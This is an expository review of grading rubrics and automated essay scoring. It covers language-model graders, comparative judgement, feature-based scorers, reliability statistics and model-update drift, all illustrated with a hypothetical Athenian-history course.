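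If the department publishes no criteria, students have to guess the markers' standards. Those whose schools or parents taught them what historians admire will guess well. The rest won't learn the standards until they get their grades, and may not learn them even then. Sadler gives a fair account of the reasons for preset criteria: students can shape their work to the task, everyone faces the same template, and the grade becomes explicable. But he argues that these aims don't require a list. Students could learn the standards by judging other students' essays, along with an anonymous one by the teacher, and then defending their judgements.

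That is a good way to teach, and 200 students could do some of it. But if it replaced criteria, students would have to trust that they had learned the marker's standards, which they couldn't check. Sadler's argument better supports keeping the list of criteria short and broad, and giving markers a way to report openly when an essay doesn't fit it, so that nobody has to adjust scores in private.

### How much detail to give a language model

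A department that uses a language model to grade has to decide how much of the rubric to put in its instructions. The evidence doesn't show that including more of it is better.

Yoshida (2025), in *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*, had four models from 2024 score 12,100 essays from an English test, using the official 375-word rubric, a 78-word summary, or no rubric. Yoshida measured their agreement with expert scores using quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements most. For three of the models, the summary did as well as the full rubric to within 0.01, and both did better than no rubric. The fourth, Gemini 1.5 Flash, agreed less with the experts as the rubric got longer, because it gave higher scores. The models' agreement with the experts was only around 0.6, whereas Yoshida puts agreement between two experts at 0.8 to 0.9.

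The effect of including the full rubric text can also depend on whether the model gives one overall score or several trait scores. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, compared full rubric text with bare labels such as "grammar" and "cohesion". For a single overall score, the full text raised the kappa of their best model, Llama 3.1 70B, from 0.533 to 0.601. When the same model scored six separate traits, the full text lowered kappa from 0.321 to 0.235. A few of the weaker models showed the opposite pattern. Kucia and colleagues suspect that long descriptions of several traits interfere with each other, but they did not test this explanation. They also used only open-weight models.

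Scoring one criterion at a time may improve agreement with human raters. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) found that agreement was higher in most comparisons when each criterion had its own request than when one request covered all of them. They also found that analytic rubrics didn't consistently outperform holistic ones, so splitting up the judgement isn't an improvement in itself.

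Question difficulty seems to explain some of the conflicting results. *Grade Like a Human* (2024) found that finer rubrics improved a model's scoring on one set of questions and worsened it on another, and attributed the difference to how hard the questions were. A detailed rubric supplies the answer when the model can't work it out.

An experiment from August 2026 points in the same direction. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, took 24 open questions from Taiwanese national examinations and had two language models, each at three settings of reasoning effort, answer them and then grade all the answers. No student wrote any of the answers and no human marked them. On twelve of the questions Lin then removed parts of the scoring guidance:

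- With the official answer, the criteria and the levels, the judges' intraclass correlation was 0.880. This is the share of score variation that comes from real differences between answers and not from who scored them.
- With the official answer alone it was 0.888, so dropping the criteria and levels changed nothing that Lin could measure.
- With neither, it fell to 0.628, scores rose by 0.074 of full marks, and the judges drifted apart.

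The title is a little misleading, because Lin counts the official answer as part of the rubric, and the official answer accounted for nearly all of the effect. An essay on Athenian democracy has no official answer, so Lin's free-form essays are the closer comparison. The guidance made no visible difference there. Under every condition, the judges' scores for the six models' essays differed by at most 0.04 of full marks. Either the essays were about equally good or the judges couldn't tell them apart, and without human markers Lin can't say which. The closest substitute for an answer key for the Athens essay would be notes on the sources, which could explain, for example, that Pericles' funeral speech is good evidence of how Athenians liked to see themselves but poor evidence of how the assembly ran.

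In *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses*, Tang, Ambrose and Cheng (2026) had four instructors and GPT-4o score handwritten answers from only twenty real students to a physics examination problem. For ten answers, they judged each of six skills once across the whole solution. For the other ten, they used a checklist that gave points for particular steps in each part. The instructors' agreement on the total score, measured by intraclass correlation, was 0.88 with the skill judgements and 0.94 with the checklist. On middling answers, it was 0.28 with the skill judgements and 0.89 with the checklist. When GPT-4o was included, with no sample answer in its instructions, the figures for middling answers were 0.30 and between 0.77 and 0.90.

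Those are large gains, but the first round had only three middling answers, and the two rounds used different students' work, so some of the improvement may come from differences in the answers. A checklist also suits a problem in mechanics, where the steps to a correct solution are few and known. It would suit the Athens essay less well, for the reasons Sadler gives.

Tang and colleagues' most useful finding for an essay course is that adding a full-credit sample answer to GPT-4o's instructions reduced its agreement with the instructors on middling answers to between −0.09 and 0.14. The instructors gave one student an average of 14.5, while the model's averages were between 3 and 6. They gave another 6.75, while the model's were between 12.5 and 15.75. Tang and colleagues think the perfect example made the model less sensitive to partial credit.

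Sample answers work better when they cover the range of quality. Huynh and colleagues used a strong, a middling and a weak essay, scored each criterion separately and added some background, and GPT-4o's agreement with human raters rose on nearly every criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch balanced their samples between answers that met a criterion and answers that didn't, and raised accuracy on chemistry answers from 78.0% to 80.7%. For the Athens course, it would be sensible to include a short essay that earns a high score and a long one that earns a low score. If the best sample is also the longest, the model may reward length, and students who read the sample may think length is what counts.

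### Publishing the criteria

Publishing the criteria is the usual remedy for hidden standards. Students who know in August that sources must support the claim can practise this by October, and they can cite the criteria if they dispute a score. Publication also commits the department to those criteria, since, as Sadler observes, handing out a list amounts to promising that nothing outside it will affect the grade.

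The drawback is that students write to the list. If the Athens department publishes "cites three sources", next year's essays will cite three sources. Nearly everyone will then earn 5 for evidence, and the criterion will stop distinguishing between students. It will also have taught them that historical work is a matter of counting. Teachers adapt as well. In *The black box of AI assessment* (April 2026), Christodoulou and Wheadon warn that if software rewarded only long-windedness, teachers would eventually teach pupils to be long-winded.

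A small Korean study, *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), suggests which criteria are easiest to satisfy on demand. Three undergraduates used a 100-point rubric to score six student essays and 24 written by AI models. The AI essays earned higher totals on average, with more points for formal features and organisation. The student essays had the highest or equal highest averages for creativity and natural Korean phrasing, the criteria on which the three readers agreed only weakly. The readers knew which essays were AI-written, and there were very few students. But any fluent writer, human or AI, can earn the points for form, and markers will agree on them, so those points contribute to the total more reliably than the rest.

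Students should be able to see the grading criteria. Keeping a bad criterion secret leaves it in place and gives an advantage to students who hear about it from last year's class. Writing to the rubric does harm only when a student can meet a criterion without having the quality it is meant to measure. A student who reads that he must explain how each source bears on his claim, and then does so, has learned what the department wanted to teach and deserves the higher score.

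When software does the grading, there may be two rubrics. Huynh and colleagues found that agreement tended to improve when the model received an edited version of the instructions and the human raters kept the original. If the department does the same, the software will score Ana's work by a different text from the one she wrote for. The two versions may mean the same thing, but she can't know that unless she sees both, so the department should publish the model's instructions along with the criteria.

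### Judging essays in pairs

Comparative judgement uses no rubric. Many judges each compare essays two at a time and decide which is better, and a program combines their decisions into a ranking. *Could comparative judgement replace traditional exam marking?*, from the English examination board AQA, explains that the ranking can be turned into grades by including some essays that exemplify the grade boundaries and seeing where the others fall around them. Without those essays, the ranking would show only that Ben did better than 170 other students, the kind of score that Glaser thought uninformative.

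The usual statistical model gives every essay a quality value and assumes that the chance of a judge preferring one essay depends only on the difference between the two values:

P(judge prefers Ana) = e^(a − b) ÷ (1 + e^(a − b)),

where a and b are the values for Ana and Ben. If the values are equal the chance is one half, and if Ana's is one unit higher it is about 0.73. The program looks for the values that best fit all the decisions. With 200 essays there are 19,900 possible pairs, but judges need only a fraction of them. If each essay appears in ten comparisons, 1,000 decisions are enough to cover the course.

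Comparative judgement answers two of Sadler's complaints, because judges can take anything into account and don't have to add up scores for separate parts. It also protects students from one eccentric marker, because many examiners judge each piece of work many times. AQA's *Comparative Judgement* presents this protection as the method's biggest advantage.

Language models can judge which of two scripts is better. No More Marking, a company that sells comparative judgement to schools, switched to this method after first asking a model for marks. Its *Can you find the AI howler?* describes combining thousands of these judgements into a scale, which human judges then check. Christodoulou is the company's director of education and Wheadon its chief executive, so their figures come from the seller of the service. They report that in creative writing, two human judges agree on the better piece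 about 85% of the time, and the AI judges agree with the human ones 82% to 83% of the time.

The AI judges come close to the human ones when measured against the 50% that chance would give. Christodoulou reviews the largest disagreements after each assessment and finds that most come from human errors, such as pressing the wrong button or being put off by bad handwriting. Neither point settles whether the judges reward the right thing. The figures are for children's creative writing, whereas judging history essays requires some knowledge of history. A judge in a hurry, human or AI, may well prefer Ben's long, fluent essay to Ana's, and if both kinds of judge do, they will agree about that pair.

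Christodoulou also reports trying to think of ways to fool the AI judges and finding none that would work. However, this was only one person's search, and the company lists proper adversarial tests among its next steps. People currently do 10% of the judging, so that a human sees every piece of writing twice.

Students lose the explanation for their grades when a department ranks essays in pairs. The department can publish sample essays and the names of the judges, but it has no criteria to publish and no evidence score to show Ana. If she asks why she came 140th, it can only answer that the judges usually preferred the other essay. She could reasonably reply that the standard is still hidden, even though more people now hold it.

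## Choosing what assigns the scores

A historian marks the Athens essays by reading them, but software must first turn each essay into numbers. The methods differ so much that two programs with the same published criteria may have little in common except the scale from 1 to 5.

*Principles of AI use in marking* (Joanna Williamson, 2026) compares software marking methods for Ofqual, which regulates school qualifications in England. The simplest software applies a fixed rule, such as giving one mark to every student who writes "oxygen". It could check whether an essay cites three sources, but not whether those sources support the claim. More complex software weighs text features selected by people, learns from essays that people have marked, or follows written instructions.

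### Page's trins and proxes

By 1966 a computer at the University of Connecticut was scoring school essays. Ellis Page coined two words to explain the method in his 1967 paper, *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*. A trin is an intrinsic quality that a reader cares about, such as apt choice of words. A prox is something the computer can measure that tends to go with a trin, such as the proportion of uncommon words.

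In the first trial, at least four teachers independently judged the overall quality of 272 high school essays. Page's team guessed which measurable features might correlate with those judgements. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and the team's programs counted 30 such features, called proxes, in each essay, including commas, dashes and spelling errors. A regression then found the weights that best reproduced the teachers' judgements. Essay length and variation in word length received the heaviest weights.

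The weighted proxes correlated at 0.71 with the teachers' judgements. Page also tested weights from one half of the essays on the other half, and printed the correlations between five judges (four teachers and the computer) under the heading "Which One is the Computer?" The correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.61, and Page considered the five judges indistinguishable for practical purposes.

Critics expected computer grading to fail on creativity, so Page had teachers rate 256 essays separately for ideas, organisation, style, mechanics and creativity. The same 30 proxes predicted creativity (0.71) about as well as ideas (0.72) and mechanics (0.69). None of the proxes measured creativity, and the programs mostly ignored word order. A program can therefore predict the scores for a criterion without measuring it. A likely explanation for the similar results is that teachers who admired an essay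 gave it higher scores on every criterion.

Page then allowed for disagreement among the teachers by dividing each correlation by the square root of their reliability. For creativity, after an adjustment for the number of proxes, this gave

0.66 ÷ √0.72 = 0.78,

which Page took as the computer's likely correlation with perfectly reliable judges. But the correction assumes that the teachers' errors were unrelated. If all of them overrated long words, that shared error would count as part of the truth. In the terms of the earlier equation, the correction removes e and leaves b.

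Page set the project aside because, as Education Week (1995) reported, there were no personal computers and students wrote their essays by hand.

### Features and weights

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), where Messick worked, has used a feature-based scorer called e-rater since 1999. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater v.2.0* (Attali and Burstein, 2005) describes a version with new features and a new way of building the model. Page's distinction still applies, since Attali and Burstein state in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* that such systems do not read or understand essays and rely on approximations of the qualities that human raters judge.

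To build a scorer of this type, people typically mark a few hundred essays on one question. The software measures features f₁ to fₖ in each essay and chooses the weights that make this sum, taken over all the essays, as small as possible:

Σ (marker's score − (w₀ + w₁f₁ + … + wₖfₖ))²

Suppose the result for the invented course were

score = 5 + 0.005 × words + 0.5 × sources cited.

Ana wrote 600 words and cited two sources, so she gets 5 + 3 + 1 = 9. Ben wrote 900 words and cited seven, so he gets 5 + 4.5 + 3.5 = 13. The main attraction of a feature-based scorer is that anyone can see why Ben is ahead. It is just as easy to see that adding sixty words would raise his score to 13.3, whether they connected his sources to his claim or were off topic.

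The weights depend on how accurately the software can measure each feature as well as on how much the feature matters. David Williamson, writing about e-rater-style scoring in 2013, described how a feature may be central to the construct but hard to measure, while a minor one is easy to measure, and the regression will tend to favour the minor one. If a feature is unrelated to the others, least squares multiplies the weight it would get if measured perfectly by the share of its measured variation that isn't error. So if half the variation in a measure of "explains the sources" is noise, its weight halves. If students who explain the sources well also write more, essay length picks up some of the lost weight.

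Designers can leave essay length out of the model, but its scores may then match the markers' less closely. Ben-Simon and Bennett criticise the use of statistics to choose a model's features in *Toward More Substantively Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring*. Such a model may best predict the scores of one group of readers and still have no well-grounded link to good writing, and its features and weights may change from one question to the next.

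The Athens department has only 200 students, so it would have to mark the whole class before it had enough essays to train the software. That might be worthwhile for a question it sets every year.

### Learning from marked work

A neural model finds its own features. Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *From Scoring to Explanations*, trained several to rate the feedback that teachers gave in mathematics lessons, using transcripts, but the steps would be the same for an essay:

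1. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers.
2. A further layer decides how much weight each sentence gets and combines the lists into one.
3. A formula converts the combined list into a score.

Training adjusts the numbers in all three steps until the scores match those people gave as closely as possible. The features it finds have no names, and most have no meaning a historian could dispute.

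In these results, the models trained for accuracy alone had mostly learned that ratings are usually near the middle. On a scale from 1 to 7, they missed the human score by 0.96 to 1.00 points on average, while giving every transcript the middle score would have missed by 0.96. The best model's scores clustered tightly around 4.14. Bueno and colleagues rank the trained models above prompted ones, whose errors ran from 1.02 to 1.98, but a scorer like that would give Ana and Ben similar scores, and the department would learn nothing about either of them.

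Researchers can examine a trained model by checking which named features are associated with its scores. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) does this for essays and reports that 90% to 95% of the importance among the leading features for expression fitted the rubric. Features of grammar and mechanics mattered less than the rubric suggests, though the researchers had matched features to criteria themselves and may have missed some. The method finds proxes for the model's behaviour, much as Page did for teachers' behaviour.

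### Prompting a language model

With a prompted language model, the department doesn't need marked essays to start. It sends the model instructions, the criteria, the student's essay, and perhaps some sample essays with their scores. It also asks for the answer in a fixed form, such as three labelled whole numbers, so that another program can read it.

The model continues this text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When it reaches the place for Ben's evidence score, it computes a probability for each possible next token. Suppose it gives 3 a probability of 0.2, 4 a probability of 0.5 and 5 a probability of 0.3. Software that always takes the most likely token returns 4, while software that draws at random using these probabilities returns 5 about three times in ten. Unless the model has already written out some reasoning, no step before the score counts up Ben's merits. As Joanna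 Williamson points out, telling a model to apply a mark scheme doesn't build the scheme into the model.

The fixed form can also fail. When Bueno and colleagues asked for exactly ten sentence numbers, models often returned more or fewer, even when allowed up to ten attempts. Other researchers have received a punctuation mark instead of a score. The department needs a rule for such replies, because retrying would give some students more draws from the model than others.

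*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) found that prompted language models scored Estonian examination essays about as accurately and consistently as human raters. It recommends choosing the best tool for each part of the rubric, including ordinary language-processing software. The Athens department could use a simple program to check the citations and something else to judge the argument.

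### What the department can know about each

This table condenses the comparison in Joanna Williamson's paper.

| | Feature-based scorer | Neural network trained only on marked work | Language model given further training on marked work | Prompted language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts can follow how the score arises | Yes | No | No | No |
| Score rests on relevant features | Designers decide | Unknown without investigation | Unknown without investigation | Unknown without investigation |
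| Identical work gets an identical score | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| Who controls the training data | The builders | The builders | The builders control the marked work, the model's provider the rest | The provider |
| Can learn bias from markers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can bring in bias from other data | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Some of these entries need qualifying. Designers who control the features may still choose irrelevant ones, as in the invented formula. A language model with further training should give the same essay nearly the same score each time if it ends in a fixed formula, as those of Bueno and colleagues do, but may not if it generates text. The "No" for prompted models holds only if the prompt doesn't include sample essays scored by the department's own markers. Providers can also update a prompted model without notice, so the model the department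 tested in September may not be the one it uses in December.

### Four claims about a machine's scores

David Williamson listed four ways that software's scores might relate to markers' scores, and each needs different evidence. The most modest is prediction, in which the software gives the score a marker would have given. Agreement with markers on new essays by similar students is enough to support a claim of prediction, because that claim doesn't cover how the software reaches its scores.

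The software's scores complement markers' scores only if the software measures some parts of the construct better than people do and other parts worse. The department would need evidence on each part, for example that the software catches misquotations that historians miss and that historians catch weak arguments that the software misses. Replication means that the software does what markers do, including making their mistakes. Showing this requires evidence about how both reach a score, and few people want to preserve the mistakes.

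To improve on markers, a program must measure the construct better than they do, so their scores can't be the only evidence of improvement. Suppose a marker's score is the merited score plus random error, with a reliability of 0.64. A perfect scorer would then have a correlation of √0.64 = 0.8 with that marker. A program that reached 0.9 would have to be reproducing some of the marker's errors. To show improvement, the department would need some other measure of understanding, such as interviews.

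Agreement alone therefore supports only the claim that the software predicts markers' scores. Bennett and Zhang, whom Joanna Williamson cites, allow one exception, though they think it unlikely in practice. If evidence fully supported the markers' scores and the software matched them almost perfectly, the two sets of scores would be interchangeable.

A department that publishes criteria has promised to grade by them, which takes more than predicting the score a human would give. Nagl (2026) draws the same contrast in *SoK*, a review of how to grade law examinations. Researchers in language processing treat an automatic grader as a predictor of the human grade, while examination law treats a grade as the application of a stated standard, with reasons. If the software gives Ana the score a historian would have given, but does so because of her commas, it has predicted the grade correctly without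 applying the criteria.

David Williamson described the move from markers to feature-based software as exchanging random error for systematic error. Prompted models can have both, since they may give the same essay different scores and those scores may all be biased in the same direction. Newton argues, in work that Joanna Williamson cites, that the public tolerates unreliable marking more readily than biased marking, so students may dislike the exchange more than the statistics suggest.

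### Whether a model has separate controls for the criteria

Sadler thought many teachers adjust the scores for separate criteria until the total matches their overall opinion. A language model might do something similar. *Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026) investigated this in 25 base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. The models scored 75 short answers, emails and essays from an English test for Taiwanese college students. Human raters had already given each response an overall score.

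Huang and colleagues first recorded the numbers inside each model at the point where it would write its score, and used a regression to predict the human score from them. On average, the best layer of a model explained 77% of the variation in human scores for the essays and 43% for the short answers.

To find how the model represents each criterion, the researchers next had another language model rewrite 26 strong answers into 104 versions, each worse on one criterion. Two trained raters, working separately, identified the intended criterion in every version. For each criterion, the researchers then subtracted the model's average internal numbers for the worse versions from those for the originals. This gave a direction, meaning the change inside the model that goes with, for example, better grammar. The directions were fairly distinct in emails and essays but not in short answers.

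Finally, they added these directions to the models' internal numbers while the models scored damaged answers. If a model had a separate control for grammar, the grammar direction should have raised the score of an answer with bad grammar more than the vocabulary direction did. The advantage was 0.0074 points, under 2% of the effect. Argument relevance, the criterion closest to what the Athens department cares about, had one of the most distinct directions, but adding it had no detectable effect, while adding the direction for spelling and punctuation had the strongest effect.

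So a model can contain information about a criterion without using it much in the score. However, Huang and colleagues measured one overall score, not a score for each criterion. A model that added up independent judgements would also give a higher total whether someone raised its judgement of vocabulary or of grammar. But when Huang and colleagues removed the component that all the directions share, the remainder no longer raised the score, which suggests that the models had one general control. The models were also small, and their scores agreed only modestly with the raters' (the median correlation was 0.41), although the seven that agreed best showed the same pattern. Larger models trained to follow instructions may behave differently.

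Human raters' scores for separate criteria are often correlated too. The test data had no separate human scores for the criteria, so Huang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models were merging criteria that raters distinguish or reproducing the correlation in raters' scores.

The Duolingo English Test deals with this by dividing writing ability into parts and letting a language model's rating affect the total only through its own part. The Athens department could similarly ask for each criterion's score in a separate request. That would stop the judgement of one criterion from directly affecting the others, but the "evidence" score could still reflect fluency.

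### Whether the written reasons explain the score

Many systems return a comment with each score, and Ben's might praise his wide range of sources. The same model writes both, and if it writes the score first, the comment can't have caused it. Joanna Williamson cites a warning by Naismith and colleagues that the reasons GPT-4 gives may rationalise scores based on something else. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025) compares the reasons models and people give to find out why their scores differ, but this can identify the cause only if the stated reasons are the real ones.

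One way to test a grader's reasons for a score is to change something that shouldn't affect them. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had models judge pairs of summaries and explain their choices. They kept the texts the same but varied the labels, using no label, the true source of each summary, the wrong source, or a meaningless badge. The explanations changed substantially with the labels. If writing "honours student" on Ana's essay changed the reasons for her score, those reasons would not come from the essay alone.

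Bueno and colleagues instead asked nine prompted models to list the ten most influential sentences in a transcript, then removed those sentences one by one and had the models score the rest. Removing all ten moved the score by only about 0.17 points on average, though rises and falls may have partly cancelled out. Removing random sentences, which they tried with three of the models, moved it even less, so the lists had some value. But the lists shared only one or two sentences with those from SHAP, a method that estimates each sentence's contribution to a trained model's score. Deleting SHAP's top sentence often moved the prompted models' scores sharply, so their own lists had probably missed something important.

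An accurate comment on an answer may not explain its score. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes a Thai bar examination answer that failed to cite one provision of the law. One examiner considered the omission decisive and gave the answer 1. Another thought the candidate had implied the provision and gave it 7. GPT-5.4 Pro gave it 5.5 and correctly noted the missing citation, but that comment doesn't explain why the score was 5.5 rather than 1.

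People can't fully report how they reach decisions either, and Zerilli and colleagues argue that critics hold AI to an unfairly high standard. Jocelyn Maclure replies that we should compare AI with people working in institutions that correct their errors. This reply suits examination boards, which train their markers, standardise their judgements and monitor them, but it is weaker for a lecturer who marks 200 essays alone over a weekend.

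The department can still make the reasons more useful by asking for them before the score. Tapwal and colleagues had models write notes on each criterion with quoted passages, locked the notes, and then had the models score from the notes alone. This made the judgements much less sensitive to labels. For the Athens essay, the notes could quote the sentence in which the student explains each source. They would have a blank beside each of Ben's seven sources, and a historian could confirm in a few minutes that the explanations are missing. But as Nagl observes, a quotation doesn't show that the passage meets the criterion, so the historian would still have to check any quoted sentences for stock phrases.

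## Checking that the same work gets the same score

Quoted sentences let a historian check one score, but the department also needs to know whether Ana's essay would have earned the same score on another day, or from another program it could equally well have chosen. The answer depends on what changes when the essay is scored again. If the department runs the same software twice, only chance can change the score. If it switches models, differences between the models can change the score too. A model's consistent tendency to favor long essays is part of the fixed error b while the department keeps that model, but it counts as random error once the model is treated as one of several the department might have used. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, hold that no definition of a repetition is right for every purpose, so whoever tests a scorer must decide which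 conditions may vary. For the Athens essays, the department can vary the run, the wording of the prompt, the model and the model's version, and then compare the software's scores with historians' scores.

Much of the evidence on the first four comes from *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, August 2026), an audit that treated 12 language models as if they were new markers whom an examination board had to vet. The models scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary school examination, on five competencies whose scores add up to a total between 0 and 1000. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays that two trained markers had already scored independently. Every model scored every essay at least three times. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and the rules for deciding them before collecting any scores, and reported the hypotheses that failed. The model calls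 cost about $460, so a university could afford a smaller version.

### Running the same essays again

Written as a formula, the intraclass correlation (ICC) is

ICC = variance between essays ÷ (variance between essays + variance from everything else)

Sunkavalli's results for the Portuguese essays show what "everything else" can include.

| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between essays, including the questions they answer | 14,552 | 60% |
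| Some models are harsher than others on all essays | 4,048 | 17% |
| A model is unusually kind or harsh to particular essays or questions | 3,716 | 15% |
| The same model gives the same essay a different score on another run | 1,877 | 8% |

The ICC for one run by a model picked at random is 14,552 ÷ 24,193 = 0.60. If the department keeps one model and changes only the run, the ICC for a typical model rises to (14,552 + 3,716) ÷ 20,145 = 0.91. The model's overall harshness no longer lowers the ICC because it is the same for every essay. Its unusually high or low scores for particular essays recur on every run, so they count as real differences between essays. Both figures are correct, so a vendor who reports an ICC should also say whether it changed the model or only the run.

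Much of the variation between runs can be avoided by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks among likely tokens. Sunkavalli used 0.7, a common default, and estimated that this setting caused 38% to 100% of the variation between runs, depending on the model. At a temperature of 0, one model gave the same scores on every run, while others still varied a little.

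Averaging several runs also steadies the score, but doesn't bring it closer to the markers' scores. Sunkavalli compared the models' errors with the typical difference between the two trained markers on each of the four sets of English essays. Even with three runs averaged, the best model's error was smaller than the markers' difference on only one set (2.63 points against 2.74). On another set, its error was 3.54 points, while the markers differed by 1.88.

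An ICC also depends on the class. If all 200 Athens essays were about equally good, the variance between essays would be small and the ICC would fall, although the scorer had not changed. Lee and Harris therefore stress a second figure, the standard error of measurement:

standard error = standard deviation of the scores × √(1 − reliability)

Suppose the Athens scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and a reliability of 0.75. The standard error is then 2 × √0.25 = 1 point. If the errors follow a bell curve, about a third of the scores would be more than a point away from the average the student would get over many repeats. The standard error is easier to use than an ICC when a place in the seminar depends on scoring 13 rather than 12. Lee and Harris also note that the error usually varies along the scale, so the department should calculate it for scores near 13.

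### Rewording the instructions

Two lecturers could word the grading prompt differently and both be faithful to the evidence criterion. A student's score shouldn't depend on whose wording is used.

Sunkavalli had 11 models rescore a sample of essays using a reworded rubric with the same meaning, then checked whether the harsher models were still the harsher ones. Of the 55 pairs of models, about three swapped places in Portuguese and about 12 did in English. A department that chose a model for its leniency in English might therefore find that it was no longer more lenient than the alternatives after the rubric was reworded.

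Changing the grading policy in a prompt has larger effects than rewording it. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* compares a strict prompt, requiring explicit evidence and complete justification, with a lenient one, crediting sound ideas that students had expressed imperfectly. The researchers added the lenient prompt after early results looked harsh. On 28 discrete mathematics exams, the lenient prompt brought all six models closer to the human markers' totals. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average error fell from 12.66 points to 8.00, but the correlation with the markers' totals also fell, from 0.58 to 0.34, so the lenient scores were worse at putting students in order.

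Which prompt is better depends on how the scores will be used. If the department only wants the best 30 students for the seminar, the prompt needs to rank students correctly. If it admits everyone with 13 or more points, the scores themselves need to be accurate. The department should decide how it will use the scores before it compares prompts, since the same results can support either prompt.

### Changing the model

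The 12 models in the audit had similar correlations with the human scores on the Portuguese essays, all between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores differed widely. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below them, a gap of 219 points on a scale of 1000. Correlation, the usual test, doesn't measure this gap because subtracting the same number from every score leaves the correlation unchanged. On the Athens scale, which runs from 3 to 15, a proportional gap would be about 2.6 points.

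The human scores for these essays came from websites where students submit practice work, and nobody knows how consistent the websites' markers were. This affects how far each model's scores appear to be from the human scores, but not how far the models are from each other. Sunkavalli could compare the models with trained markers on the English essays. On each set of those essays, the two markers' averages differed by at most 1% of the score range, while the highest and lowest model averages were 15% to 33% of the range apart.

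Harshness matters most at a cut-off. With a pass mark of 600, the cheap model Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays, judged by the human scores. Sunkavalli then used 100 human-marked essays to estimate how harsh the model was on average and added that amount to its scores. Wrongful fails dropped to 10%, but the model now wrongly passed 16%, so it still misplaced about a quarter of the essays. This correction removes a model's overall harshness but not its differences from the human scores on particular essays.

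It also assumes that the model is equally harsh on good and bad work. On the Portuguese essays, the models averaged 62 points above the human scores for the weakest fifth and 216 below for the strongest fifth. Some of this difference would appear with a second human marker too, since an essay lands in the top fifth partly because its first marker was generous. To allow for this, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by the first marker's scores and compared the models with the second marker. The models still compressed the scores on two of the four sets, but they didn't on a third, and they spread the scores out on the set of long narratives. A department needs two human scores for each essay in its sample to check whether its software marks down the best students.

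Sunkavalli also tested for halo, in which a general impression of an essay spreads into the scores for separate criteria. After allowing for each essay's quality and each scorer's harshness, the leftover scores for different criteria correlated more strongly for models (a mean of 0.26) than for human markers (0.15), but the models had scored Portuguese essays and the humans English ones. When the models scored the same English essays on the same traits, the result reversed. On one set, the median halo was 0.19 for the models and 0.36 and 0.47 for the two markers. Sunkavalli regards the question as open, partly because the second test was run only after the first result was known. Requesting the score for each competency separately roughly halved halo in the six models tried, which gives the Athens department another reason to score claim, evidence and context separately.

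### When the provider updates the model

The audit included five model upgrades, four within one family. All five changed the average score on the Portuguese essays by more than chance could explain.

| Upgrade | Change in average score (out of 1000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
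| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

The two Claude Sonnet upgrades shifted scores in opposite directions, so the effect of a provider's last update doesn't predict the effect of its next one. Suppose the Athens department scored the first hundred essays on Friday and the rest after an update as large as the second Sonnet one. Students in the second batch would lose about 1.6 points each on the department's scale. The procedure would have treated the two groups differently even though the rubric and prompt were the same.

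Sunkavalli predicted that updates would be "silent", shifting scores without changing agreement with humans, but agreement also changed in four of the five cases. Still, checking the scores directly is more efficient than tracking agreement. The department can keep a fixed set of essays, score them with the old and new versions, and test whether the average difference is zero. With 20 essays, this would catch four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Catching the smallest shift would take about 100 essays. The test also shows the direction and size of the change, which the department needs to correct the scores.

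Providers sometimes withdraw older models. Partway through the audit, the provider closed off access to Claude Sonnet 4 as a legacy model, so it never scored the English essays. A department that had graded with it last term could no longer reproduce those scores.

### Comparing the software with markers

The usual measure of agreement between software and a marker is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK):

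QWK = 1 − Σ (i − j)² Oᵢⱼ ÷ Σ (i − j)² Eᵢⱼ

Here i is the marker's score and j is the software's. Oᵢⱼ is the number of essays that received that pair of scores. Eᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance if the marker and the software had each given the same total of each score as they actually did, but independently of each other. Squaring the difference between the scores makes a two-level disagreement count four times as much as a one-level disagreement. As with any kappa, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

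Suppose a historian and the software each sort 100 invented essays into three bands:

| Historian's band | Software: low | Software: middle | Software: high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Middle | 5 | 50 | 5 | 60 |
| High | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 15 | 70 | 15 | 100 |

The two sets of scores agree exactly on 70 essays and differ by one band on the other 30, so the top sum is 30. The expected number of essays in each cell is its row total times its column total, divided by 100. This puts 46 essays one band apart and 6 essays two bands apart, so the bottom sum is 46 + 4 × 6 = 70. QWK is therefore 1 − 30 ÷ 70 = 0.57.

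Software that put every essay in the middle band would reach 60% exact agreement with a QWK of 0, so 70% is less impressive than it sounds. The software's QWK of 0.57 is "moderate" on a common scale, but neither figure shows where the errors fall. The software moves half of the historian's low essays and half of the high ones into the middle. If the high band decided who joined the seminar, ten of the 20 students whom the historian would admit would lose their places, and five others would get in. The department should look at the whole table before it quotes either figure.

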